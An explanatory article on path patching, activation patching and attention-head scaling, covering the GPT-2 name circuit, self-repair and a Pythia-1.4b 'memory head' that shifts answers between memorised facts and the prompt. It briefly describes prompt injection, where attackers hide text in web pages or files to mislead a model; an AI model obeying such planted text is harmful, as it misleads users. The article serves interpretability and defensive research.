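# Path patching and attention-head pruning: locating and controlling whether a language model answers from memory or from context

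## Answering from memory or from the prompt: the background

Given the prompt "The capital of France is Rome. Q: What is the capital of France? A:", a language model could plausibly answer "Paris", which it learned in training, or "Rome", which the prompt gives as the capital. A model's *parametric memory* (*memory* for short) is the knowledge that training leaves in its weights. The *context* is the text in the prompt, including any document a search tool has added. A *knowledge conflict* occurs when memory and context support different answers.

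Since 2023, several groups have searched for the parts of language models that resolve such conflicts. They have looked mostly at *attention heads*, small units that move information from one word of the prompt to another, and then switched heads off or rescaled them to see whether the answer changes.

Whether a user wants the model to answer from memory or from the prompt depends on the case. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of the men's football World Cup. A model trained on text from before the 2026 final has learned that Argentina are world champions, but a user who writes at the top of the prompt that Spain beat them wants the model to answer accordingly. A system that retrieves documents also needs the model to use the prompt, since there is little point in fetching a document that the model then ignores. But the text in the prompt can also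 be false, or planted. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides text in a web page or file that the model will process, and the user would much rather have the answer from memory. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, therefore test their methods both on datasets where the context is false and on datasets where it counts as correct.

Ordinary documents produce plenty of disagreement without any attacker. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) compared models' answers without a document against the documents that accompany five question-answering datasets. For Llama2-7B the two conflicted on 82% of the questions in NewsQA and 28% of those in SearchQA; for the larger Mixtral-8x7B the figures were 78% and 14%. (Some of this is presumably the model guessing wrongly about things it never learned,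 so the figures probably overstate how often a well-learned fact meets a contradiction.)

A model that answers "Rome" after reading a false text has preferred context to memory only if it had an answer in memory to begin with. Researchers therefore usually ask the question first without the false text. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) collected each model's unaided answer and then constructed evidence against it. *Task Matters* (2025) used a stricter test, keeping an item only if the model took the same side under every rewording of the prompt.

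### One false sentence or a whole false passage

The France prompt is a *substitution conflict*, a single false sentence with the wrong answer in place of the right one. A *coherent conflict* is a passage that supports the false answer. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, give an example of each using the footballer Lionel Messi. Their substitution version is the sentence "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball." Their coherent version adds that Messi is a professional, entered the NBA through the draft and is famous for playing on the court.

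Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, followed the false context on 67.5% of the substitution prompts and 98.3% of the coherent ones. The version that Meta tuned to follow instructions did so on 26.3% and 95.4%. The tuned model therefore followed a bare false claim far less often than the original did, but followed the longer passage almost as often. According to *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), a similar difference in prompts explains an apparent contradiction between two older results: models kept to memory 47% of the time in a 2021 experiment that swapped names inside a passage, but followed the context 96% of the time in a 2023 experiment with fluently written counter-evidence.

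### From tokens to the next word

A language model turns each *token* of the prompt (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of *layers*. In the France prompt, the model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, the colon after "A". Anything the model computes from "France" and "Rome" has to reach that position to affect the answer.

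Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a feed-forward block, the *MLP*. The heads and the MLP each compute an output from the vector at a position and add it to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the *residual stream* in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything the heads and MLPs have added at that position so far. Nearly all the work on knowledge conflicts relies on this fact.

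A head reads at some positions and writes to another. To choose where to read, it computes a *query* vector at the position it will write to and a *key* vector at that position and every earlier one. It multiplies the query with each key, and a good match gives a high weight; the weights add up to one. The head then computes a *value* vector at each position, averages the values by those weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix so that the result fits the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, put the whole operation in one line:

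head output at position *i* = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼ · W_V · W_O

Here xⱼ is the residual stream at position *j*, aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from the query-key match, and W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices. The query-key part determines where the head reads, and the value-output part determines what it writes as a result. On the France prompt, a head that puts most of its weight on "Rome" and copies it will push the answer towards Rome. A head that reads at "France" and whose value and output matrices map a country to its capital will push the answer towards Paris.

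The second of those heads can favour the memorised answer without storing it. Much of the evidence on stored facts points to MLPs, which work on each position separately and cannot read the others. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) starts from earlier findings that MLPs in the early layers add facts about a subject to the vector at the subject's last token, before the model has reached the words that specify which fact the question is about. An MLP may therefore add "Paris" to the vector at "France", and a later head may only carry it to the end of the prompt.

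After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by the *unembedding matrix*, which holds one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a raw score, its *logit*. A function called softmax then exponentiates the logits and divides by their total, which makes them probabilities. For a contest between two words only the *logit difference* counts:

P(Paris) / P(Rome) = e^(logit of Paris − logit of Rome)

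Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum too, with one term for each head and each MLP. Here is an invented example with three heads:

| Component | Adds to Paris | Adds to Rome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, reads at "France" | 2.0 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Head B, reads at "Rome" | 0.3 | 2.4 | −2.1 |
| Head C, reads at "capital" | 0.8 | 0.2 | +0.6 |
| MLPs and the original token vector | 1.1 | 0.6 | +0.5 |
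| Total | 4.2 | 3.7 | +0.5 |

The model prefers Paris, but only by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. Head B makes the largest single contribution and still loses. (One complication is that real models rescale the final vector before the last multiplication. To split the total cleanly, researchers hold that scale fixed.)

Real models seem to add up facts in this way. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" in Pythia-2.8b, an open model built for research. Some heads attended to "Colosseum" and raised the scores of words connected with it, such as Italy and Rome. Others attended to "country" and raised the scores of many countries, regardless of the subject. Italy gained from both groups and scored highest, although most of the individual contributions could not have produced the answer alone.

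### Reading a head's output as a vote

In a real model, researchers can compute the last column of that table directly. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) calls the method *head attribution*. It multiplies one head's output at the last position by that head's share of the output matrix, then takes the dot product of the result with two unembedding columns, one for the memorised answer and one for the answer in the prompt. Subtracting one dot product from the other gives the head's contribution to the logit difference, and the sign shows which answer the head favours. Pythia-1.4b has 24 layers of 16 heads, so a single prompt yields 384 of these values.

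A *memory head* is a head whose output favours the memorised answer on a given test, and a *context head* is one whose output favours the answer in the prompt. The labels describe how a head behaves on that test. Yu and colleagues say in a footnote that their memory head may well have other functions, and that other heads may serve the same function.

The *logit lens* applies the same projection on a larger scale. It multiplies the entire residual stream after a given layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the model had stopped there, which gives a score for Paris against Rome at each layer. When Fouilhé and colleagues ran it on 31 models, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. The models may have chosen earlier, though, because the lens detects a preference only once that preference is in a form the unembedding matrix can read.

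In early layers that form can be quite different. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that in GPT-Neo-2.7B, another open model, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21, while the paper's own corrected lens gave interpretable output there. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) explains that the unembedding matrix is suited to vectors in the final layer's format, which an intermediate vector does not yet have. The paper uses a newer tool, the J-Lens, which first translates the vector using the average effect that a small change at that layer has on the final layer.

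A better translation doesn't help with heads that work indirectly. Suppose a head in layer 5 writes something that no output word matches, and a head in layer 15 uses it to determine which tokens to attend to. Projecting the layer-5 head onto the vocabulary will then give a few words, possibly suggestive ones, that are unrelated to what the head contributes. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) calls such readings "illusory" and criticizes many studies for still justifying them only by how plausible they look.

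Even an accurately measured vote is only correlational evidence until someone changes the head and checks the answer. According to the table, removing head A should lower the difference from +0.5 to −1.0, so that the model answers Rome. This assumes that the other rows stay the same, but in practice they often change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts in two ways. They projected the layer's output onto the vocabulary, and they replaced that output with one from a different prompt to see how the answer changed. Outside the late layers the two measures agreed poorly, and the projection usually showed the bigger effect, because later layers compensated for part of what the replacement removed. In one example, when the researchers knocked out the attention heads of layer 18, those of layer 20 contributed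 more. This compensation is called *self-repair*, and because of it a head can cast a large vote and still be dispensable.

So researchers intervene by setting a head's output to zero (*pruning* or *ablation*), multiplying it by some factor, or replacing it with the head's output from another prompt. *Path patching* makes this replacement only along chosen routes through the network.

### Carrying, deciding and being useful to change

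An experiment on heads can be after three different things, and papers on knowledge conflicts slide between them rather easily.

**Which heads carry the information?** These heads move "Paris" or "Rome" to the last position. Head attribution is decent evidence here if the head acts on the output directly, but the presence of information does not show that the model uses it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a clear example in image models that count objects. In the last layer, a simple classifier could recover the count from the objects' vectors, but swapping those vectors no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same swap changed the answer, although the classifier could recover little there.

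**Which heads control the choice between sources?** Heads A and B might contribute on every prompt, while an earlier head raises or lowers the weight B puts on "Rome" depending on how the false claim is worded. Attribution would then pick out A and B, even though the choice depends on the earlier head, which directly promotes neither city. There may also be no head that controls the choice. In the table above, no component compares the two sources; several contributions are added together, and the total for Paris is slightly higher.

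Removing a head can change the answer whether the head compares memory and the prompt or only delivers one of them, so the change doesn't show which it does. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe this as the gap between causal relevance and causal role. They advise stating beforehand what operation the head performs, then deriving which later quantities an intervention should change and which it should leave alone. If a head decides between the sources, intervening on it should change how much the heads that deliver them contribute.

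**Which heads are useful to change?** This is an engineering question, and it can have a good answer even when the other two have none. Pruning head A makes the model say Rome whether A arbitrates between sources or only recalls capitals. But if A only recalls capitals, pruning it may also make the model get the capital of France wrong when the prompt contains no false sentence. Changing a useful head therefore has to shift the answer as intended on prompts that weren't used to select the head, and do little harm elsewhere. It should also work better than changing a random head. Pandere and colleagues found that suppressing the context heads selected by their scores sharply reduced how often models followed the prompt, while suppressing the same number of random heads from the late layers made almost no difference.

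## How path patching works, and the GPT-2 circuit it was first used on

Suppose a researcher suspects that one head makes a model answer "Rome" to the France prompt. *Activation patching* tests this with a second, *corrupted* prompt that changes the relevant information, such as one that begins "The capital of France is Paris." The researcher runs both prompts and stores the head's output on the corrupted one, then reruns the original with the stored output in place of the head's own. If "Rome" becomes less likely relative to "Paris", the head's output carries information that differs between the two prompts and affects the answer.

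Every later layer reads the altered residual stream, though, and can respond to it. The measured change therefore mixes the head's own contribution with the reactions of everything after it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to separate the two. To test whether a head acts on the output without going through any other head:

1. Run the original prompt and store the output of every head.
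2. Run the corrupted prompt and store the same outputs.
3. Run the original prompt again with the chosen head set to its value from the corrupted run. Hold all the other heads at their stored values from the original run, so that none of them can react.
4. Record how far the logit difference has moved from its value in step 1.

Wang and colleagues average the result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

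The same procedure, with one more run, can test a route between two heads. For example, a researcher may want to know whether an early head influences which positions a later head attends to. In step 3, the researcher records the query vector that the later head would have computed from the altered residual stream. A final run on the original prompt inserts that query into the later head and lets everything after it respond as usual. If the answer changes, the early head affects it through the later head's query.

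### Direct and total effect

McGrath and colleagues define these quantities using terms from causal inference. The *total effect* of changing a component is the change in the output when everything downstream can also change. Activation patching measures this effect. The *direct effect* is the change in the output when all other components stay at their original values.

The two can differ a lot. In this invented example, head A adds 2 to Paris and head B adds 3 to Rome. Head C adds nothing while B is working, but adds 1.5 to Rome if B is missing.

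| Run | Head A | Head B | Head C | Rome's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2 | +3 | 0 | +1 |
| B set to zero, C frozen | −2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| B pruned, C free to respond | −2 | 0 | +1.5 | −0.5 |

B has a direct effect of 3 and a total effect of 1.5. Both numbers are correct, and by either measure pruning B flips the answer to Paris. But if A had added only 1 to Paris, Rome would have led by 2, and it would still lead by 0.5 after B was pruned, even though B has the largest direct effect of any head. This matters for knowledge conflicts because PH3, a method for handling them, uses path patching to select which heads to prune.

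What counts as a "direct" effect also depends on whether the MLPs are frozen. Wang and colleagues freeze only the other heads and let the MLPs and the normalisation recompute, so their direct effect includes the patched head's influence through the MLPs. McGrath and colleagues freeze the MLPs as well. If the normalisation scale is also fixed, the direct effect can be calculated without a patched run, as the head's attribution on the corrupted prompt minus its attribution on the original prompt.

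The choice can change the result considerably, because late MLPs often counteract what the heads promote. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a component that adds *x* to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. If the later component is an MLP, freezing it gives a direct effect of *x*, while the procedure of Wang and colleagues gives 0.3*x*.

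### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues developed the method on a task with no conflict between memory and context. The prompt is a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right next word is "Mary", the *indirect object*. They used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. Over 100,000 such sentences, it scored the right name above the other one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The corrupted prompts had the same wording but three unrelated names, so no name was repeated and there was no right answer.

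Wang and colleagues started at the output and patched the direct path from each of the 144 heads to the logits. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of them raised the score of "Mary" and attended mostly to that name when the model was about to predict the next word. To test whether these three heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at various names, just after the first MLP, and multiplied it by each head's value and output matrices and then by the unembedding matrix. The original name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these three heads *name movers*. Two other heads lowered the score of the names they attended to.

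The researchers next investigated why the name movers read at "Mary" and not at "John". By patching the routes into the name movers' queries, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8, the *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject). These read at the second "John" and write a signal at the end of the prompt that reduces the name movers' attention to "John". Part of the signal identifies the name itself, and a larger part identifies the position where it first occurred. When the researchers replaced the four heads' outputs with ones in which both parts pointed to the wrong name, the logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now gave "John" a higher logit than "Mary", by about as much as it had previously favored "Mary".

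The S-inhibition heads therefore control which name the name movers output as the answer. If a model has heads that determine whether it answers from memory or from context, they may well also act indirectly, through other heads. Finding them would then require the longer version of path patching, with another head's query as the target.

Working back through the remaining layers gave a *circuit*, a set of components and connections that together produce the behaviour. It has 26 heads in seven classes:

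| Class | Heads | What they do on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Read from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Signal the same repetition, using the mark left by the previous token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
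| Name movers | 3 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the names they read |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly copy names once the name movers are gone |

The model kept 87% of its logit difference when the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average. Because the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" too could mislead the model. The researchers tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, against 0.7% on the ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so 0.4% of the time.

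The circuit failed a harder test of completeness. A complete circuit should keep behaving like the full model when the same heads are removed from both, but a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal created a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit's logit difference and the model's, most of the original 3.56.

### The backup heads

Wang and colleagues found the last class in the table while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They removed all three at once, expecting the model to fail, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. A second round of path patching, on the model without its name movers, showed that other heads now supplied the answer. They kept the eight with the largest effects. Four of these closely resembled ordinary name movers, two copied both names about equally, and the other two behaved differently again. One of the negative name movers even switched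 sides and began to support "Mary". (Later work links this to *copy suppression*, in which a head lowers the score of a word that the model is already about to predict.)

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal and got a similar result, a drop of 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. When they removed the eight backups along with the name movers, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from removing each head alone.

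They also tested whether they could find the backups without knowing them in advance. Their method measures the effect of removing each head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. Given one known backup and one other head, it ranked the backup higher about 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed only on the intact model and 50% for guessing. When the heads removed at the start were three others that did similar damage, the method got about 40%, which is below chance. Anyone pruning memory heads or context heads may therefore need to redo the list of heads to prune after the first round.

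### Why later components make up for a missing one

Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues ruled that out as a general explanation, because their model was trained without dropout and still showed self-repair. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later components restored roughly 70% of the lost logit.

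Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair on ordinary text by removing single heads from models of several families. They measured it by subtracting the change in a head's direct effect from the change in the logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed some repair on average, but it was rarely complete. For the same head, it varied enormously from one word to the next, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

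Part of self-repair comes from normalization. Before the final multiplication, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. This can happen even when no head or MLP comes after the removed one. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that it accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. They traced another part to individual MLP neurons that had been counteracting the head and did so less once it was removed.

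Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this opposition is the main explanation and that nothing "switches on". In the three-head example, suppose instead that B adds 4.5 to Rome and that C always subtracts a third of whatever B adds, here 1.5. With A at −2, Rome still leads by 1. Pruning B also removes C's subtraction, leaving −2. The total effect is again 1.5 smaller than the direct effect, as it was when C was a dormant backup. Weakening B by degrees can distinguish the two cases, which removing it completely can't. A backup that switches on stays idle until B has been weakened past some threshold, whereas a counterweight changes in proportion to B's output.

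Ahmad and colleagues ran that graded experiment on four instruction-tuned models that judged statements true or false. The intervention could reach 81 downstream units, mostly neurons, and 68 of them responded to the dose. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the responses at intermediate doses fairly well. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same pattern, all as counterweights. The evidence for proportional responses is good on these two narrow tasks. It is less clear whether most self-repair is proportional, because Rushing and Nanda found it very noisy on ordinary text.

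Components commonly oppose each other in unmodified models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this tendency can't explain its backup heads.

### Testing a whole set of routes

Wang and colleagues patched one route at a time and looked for a change. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned the test around. A researcher names every route that supposedly matters, feeds the corrupted input to all the others at once, and checks whether the output stays the same. To make this possible, they rewrite the network so that each route from input to output has its own copy of the input. The score is

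proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the unimportant routes corrupted) / (average change with all the routes corrupted)

A score of 100% means the named routes account for the behaviour on every prompt tested.

They tried this on *induction*, which means continuing a repeated sequence. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model predicts "athan". In the standard explanation, one head marks each token with the token before it, and a second head uses those marks to find what followed last time. In a small two-layer model, the routes in that explanation accounted for only 28.2% of what the model's two induction heads did. Adding routes through other first-layer heads and letting the match extend over several tokens raised this to 55.2%.

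Much of the rest came from a single head that also repeated earlier words regardless of what came before them. Including the routes for this behavior raised the score to 73.5%. The label "induction head" was accurate but described only part of what this head did, so the label "memory head" may also be incomplete.

A high score shows that the named routes are sufficient, but the list may still be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among identical voters, where any majority predicts the result perfectly and the remaining voters look irrelevant. The score also applies only to the kind of prompts tested.

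### The corrupted prompt, the metric and the replacement value

Patching can only detect information that differs between the two prompts. If the corrupted version of the France prompt says "Madrid" instead of "Rome", a head that recalls Paris from memory gives much the same output on both, so patching it has little effect. To find that head, the researcher would have to change the country and keep "Rome".

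Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give a real example with the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number. GPT-2 small continues it with another number 88.1% of the time. When they added random noise to the input of one head, that rate fell to 82.5%, but patching in the head's output from a prompt with a different number left it at 88.0%. The head probably helps the model recognise that the prompt contains a number, and both prompts contained one.

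Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested such choices systematically. They patched in the opposite direction from Wang and colleagues, restoring original values in a corrupted run. When they changed the second "John" in the name prompts to "Mary", which altered which name was the right answer, activation patching found three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they instead changed the first two names, which are the ones the name movers copy, almost every variant of the method found all three name movers.

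They advise against corrupting prompts with random noise, because it can break the mechanism under study. On clean prompts, the name movers put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. With noise added to the second "John", they put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other. On factual prompts in the larger GPT-2 XL, noise made the middle MLP layers look two to five times as important as swapping one subject for another did.

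A search can also miss heads because of the metric it uses. After the change to the second "John", the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03. A head that works against that answer could lower the probability by 0.03 at most, so Zhang and Nanda missed one of the two negative name movers when they searched by probability. Logits can go below zero, and searching by logit difference found both. The logit difference is also unaffected by heads that raise the logits of all names equally.

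Then there is the value that replaces the head's output:

- **Zero** is the simplest choice, and it is what pruning does. But later components may depend on the head's usual output as a constant, and Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results. Rushing and Nanda show a head in Pythia-160M whose zeroing sometimes *raised* the score of the word it had been supporting, purely through the change in normalisation.
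- **The mean** over many prompts keeps what those prompts have in common and removes what varies. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, which preserved the fact that a name was present but not which name it was.
- **A resampled value** comes from another prompt, so it is at least an output that the head really produces. Single samples are erratic, and McGrath and colleagues used 15 for each measurement.

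These interventions also differ in strength. Ahmad and colleagues put them on a common scale, where +1 is the head's normal signal, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. A swap with an opposite prompt gives −1, which is twice as large a change as removing the signal. Replacing the head's output with zero or the mean gives a value that varies between prompts. A head's path patching score can therefore differ from the effect of pruning it, even without self-repair.

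Recent tests suggest that these choices also matter for whole circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the type of ablation, the corruption, the metric, the size threshold and several other settings, using options taken from published code. The resulting circuits scored 0.27 on its measure of instability, against 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. This is better than chance but still a concern, although the test covered only one model and one task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites an experiment on the name task in which each combination of method and metric found a different part of the known circuit and none found all of it. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), swapping a few example prompts for equivalent ones can change the result. Its procedure guarantees the same circuit if the set of examples changes by no more than a fixed number of edits.

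Combining several searches for a circuit seems to help. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, in a competition between circuit-finding methods, entries did particularly well if they pooled different methods or filtered out components whose contribution was unstable.

### Faster estimates from gradients

Patching heads one at a time takes a separate run for each head and each pair of prompts. That means 144 runs for GPT-2 small and 1,200 for GPT-2 XL, before anyone considers routes between heads. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects together:

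estimated effect = (corrupted output − original output) · (gradient of the logit difference with respect to that output)

The gradient measures how the logit difference responds to a tiny change in the head's output, and the formula assumes that the response stays proportional to the change over the whole swap. According to the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), scoring all the heads takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many there are. Variants of the method score the connections between components or average the gradient over several points between the two runs.

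The estimates are often good enough. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods on a common benchmark, and attribution patching was in one of the two groups that located circuits best. Methods in the other group train a mask that selects which components to keep. But attribution patching handles backup heads poorly, because a gradient computed while B is working doesn't capture a head that reacts only when B is gone. In the original three-head example, the formula would put the effect of removing B at 3, when the true total effect is 1.5. It would get the total effect right if C were a proportional counterweight instead. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, gradient scores from the intact model ranked a backup above another head only 58% to 67% of the time.

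### Extracting a fact or passing it on

Suppose patching a head removes "Paris" from the answer. The head may have extracted the capital itself or only passed on what an earlier MLP had added. The patch doesn't distinguish these cases, because it replaces the head's output, which contains "Paris" either way. Path patching can trace the routes into the head and find earlier components that matter, but the same question then applies to each of them.

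One way to avoid this is to leave the incoming residual stream alone and change the weights that act on it. A researcher can train a copy of the model on a new fact, move only some of the copy's weights into the original, and see which ones let the original output the fact.

The copying test that Wang and colleagues ran on the name movers is a simpler way to check a single head, since it feeds the head a known input and examines the output. A test of a suspected memory head would use the vector at "France" from before the MLPs have added anything about its capital. If the head outputs "Paris", it can extract the fact itself.

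## Scaling one head in Pythia-1.4b, and the 2026 reproduction on 31 models

Yu and colleagues tested the model on world capitals, using prompts in the same form as the France prompt. They paired 248 countries, plus a few alternative names, with other countries' capitals to make 62,992 prompts. They had the model generate an answer and checked which of the two cities it contained. Pythia-1.4b named the city from the prompt 26% of the time and the memorised capital 43% of the time. Most of the remaining answers repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda".

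Pythia's training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each country and city appears in its 210 million documents. The more common the country, the more often the model gave the memorised capital. The model answered with the false city more often when that city was rare, such as Palikir in Micronesia, than when it was common, such as Beijing. Larger Pythia models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, relied more on memory, first for common countries and then for rare ones.

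### Choosing a head and reversing it

To find heads that favour one source, Yu and colleagues sampled 200 prompts spread evenly over ten bands of country frequency. The model had answered half of them from memory and half from context. They used head attribution on these prompts to shortlist some of the model's 384 heads. They then multiplied each shortlisted head's value vectors by various factors, and kept the head and factor that changed the most answers in the intended direction. The memory head was head 7 in layer 15, written 15.7, with a factor of −0.7.

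On the full set of prompts, that change raised context answers from 26% to 86.2% (the abstract gives 88%) and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%. It also removed the effect of frequency, so the model gave the false capital from the prompt about as often for well-known countries as for obscure ones.

This method uses head attribution and scaling rather than path patching. The search would probably have missed a head that works by changing where other heads attend, as the S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2 small.

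The negative factor matters a great deal for what the result means. A head's attention weights don't depend on its value vectors, so multiplying those vectors by some number multiplies the head's whole output by the same number. A factor of 1 leaves the head alone and 0 prunes it. At −0.7, the head subtracts 70% of what it used to add. Here is the effect on head A from the invented example in the first section, which added 2.0 to Paris and 0.5 to Rome, if nothing else in the model reacts:

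| Factor on head A | Adds to Paris | Adds to Rome | Paris's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 2.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 0 (pruned) | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| −0.7 | −1.4 | −0.35 | −2.05 |

Reversing the head moves the lead by 2.55, while pruning it moves the lead by 1.5. If Paris had started 2 points ahead, pruning would have left it 0.5 ahead, but reversing the head would still have flipped the answer to Rome. So the 86.2% measures how far the researchers could push the model by making this head count against the memorised answer, not how much the model normally depends on the head.

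The memory head's factor was more extreme in other models, at −2.8 in Pythia-2.8b and −6.8 in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 XL, the head therefore subtracted almost seven times its usual contribution. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) points out that pruning a head, which sets its factor to zero, already gives later layers an input they never received in training. Large negative factors presumably take the model further from its training inputs.

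Scaling the value vectors at least targets the right head. Huang found code that looks correct but sets part of the attention layer's output to zero *after* the output matrix has mixed the heads together, so it removes part of every head's contribution without fully removing any head. In GPT-2 small, the faulty and correct versions had no heads in common among the five each ranked as most important.

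### What the reversed head changed

Answers naming the prompt's city rose by about 60 percentage points, while memorised answers fell by only 39. The other 21 points were a net gain from prompts on which the model had previously named neither city.

The intervention also changed how the model phrased its answers. Before it, 7,961 answers began "The capital of [country] is". Afterwards 57,440 did, about 91% of all the prompts, and 92% of those answers went on to give the false city. The false sentence in the prompt starts with the same words, so a model that has begun to repeat it will naturally finish it the same way. Yu and colleagues suggest that turning down the memory head makes the model attend more to the prompt and copy from it, and say that this needs further experiments. It's also possible that the head mainly affects how the answer opens, and the choice of city follows from that.

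The researchers examined what head 15.7 generally writes by breaking the product of its value and output matrices into directions, ordered by strength, and multiplying each by the unembedding matrix. Many of the resulting words were geographical, such as Italian, Naples, Greek, Athens, Kansas, Nebraska and Brazil. A context head analysed the same way showed no such pattern. They conclude that head 15.7 promotes geographical information rather than some abstract "truthfulness". More than one head can serve as the "memory head", even in this one model on this one task. On a different sample of prompts, the researchers found that reversing another head, 11.11, worked about as well, though the words they decoded from it were harder to interpret.

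Pushing the model towards memorised answers was much harder. Scaling head 15.7 up raised their share only from 43% to about 50%, and reversing the context head had a similarly small effect. Yu and colleagues think that facts stored in the MLPs may limit what attention heads alone can do. A lack of knowledge is unlikely to be the reason, since Fouilhé and colleagues report that models of this size recall at least 85% of the capitals when the prompt contains no false sentence. The small effects make such heads less promising as a defence against prompt injection.

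The researchers tried the same heads and factors, without any new tuning, on CounterFact, a dataset of facts about many subjects. A typical prompt is "Apple A5 is developed by Google. Apple A5 is created by". Reversing the head reduced memorised answers, but it also reduced context answers and produced more answers that matched neither. It made the model worse at the task instead of moving its answers from one source to the other.

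Yu and colleagues don't report the effect of scaling a random head by the same factor. Huang used random heads as a control in an experiment on GPT-2 small, which had to continue a repeated sequence of words. Pruning the five heads that mattered most on one half of the examples lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on the other half, compared with an average of 0.03 for random sets of five. But pruning them also hurt the model on arithmetic, and a larger rerun found no convincing evidence that, relative to random heads, they mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. Head 15.7 may be similarly unspecialized. Scaling it has a huge effect on questions about capitals, but the CounterFact result gives little reason to think that its specific function is to select memory over context.

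### Thirty-one models

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the behavioural experiments in 2026. They ran the capitals test on 31 models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral-3, using 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. They also tested five other relations from ParaConflict, a dataset by Li, Chen and Tong: athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' headquarters and founders, and countries' official languages. They did not repeat the head attribution or the scaling, and their only internal analysis used the logit lens. Their study therefore tests Yu and colleagues' behavioural findings, but leaves open whether head 15.7 or anything like it works elsewhere.

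In the reproduction, Pythia-1.4b gave the memorised capital on about 39% of prompts, close to the original 43%. The rate was 67% for the most common tenth of countries and 11% for the rarest tenth.

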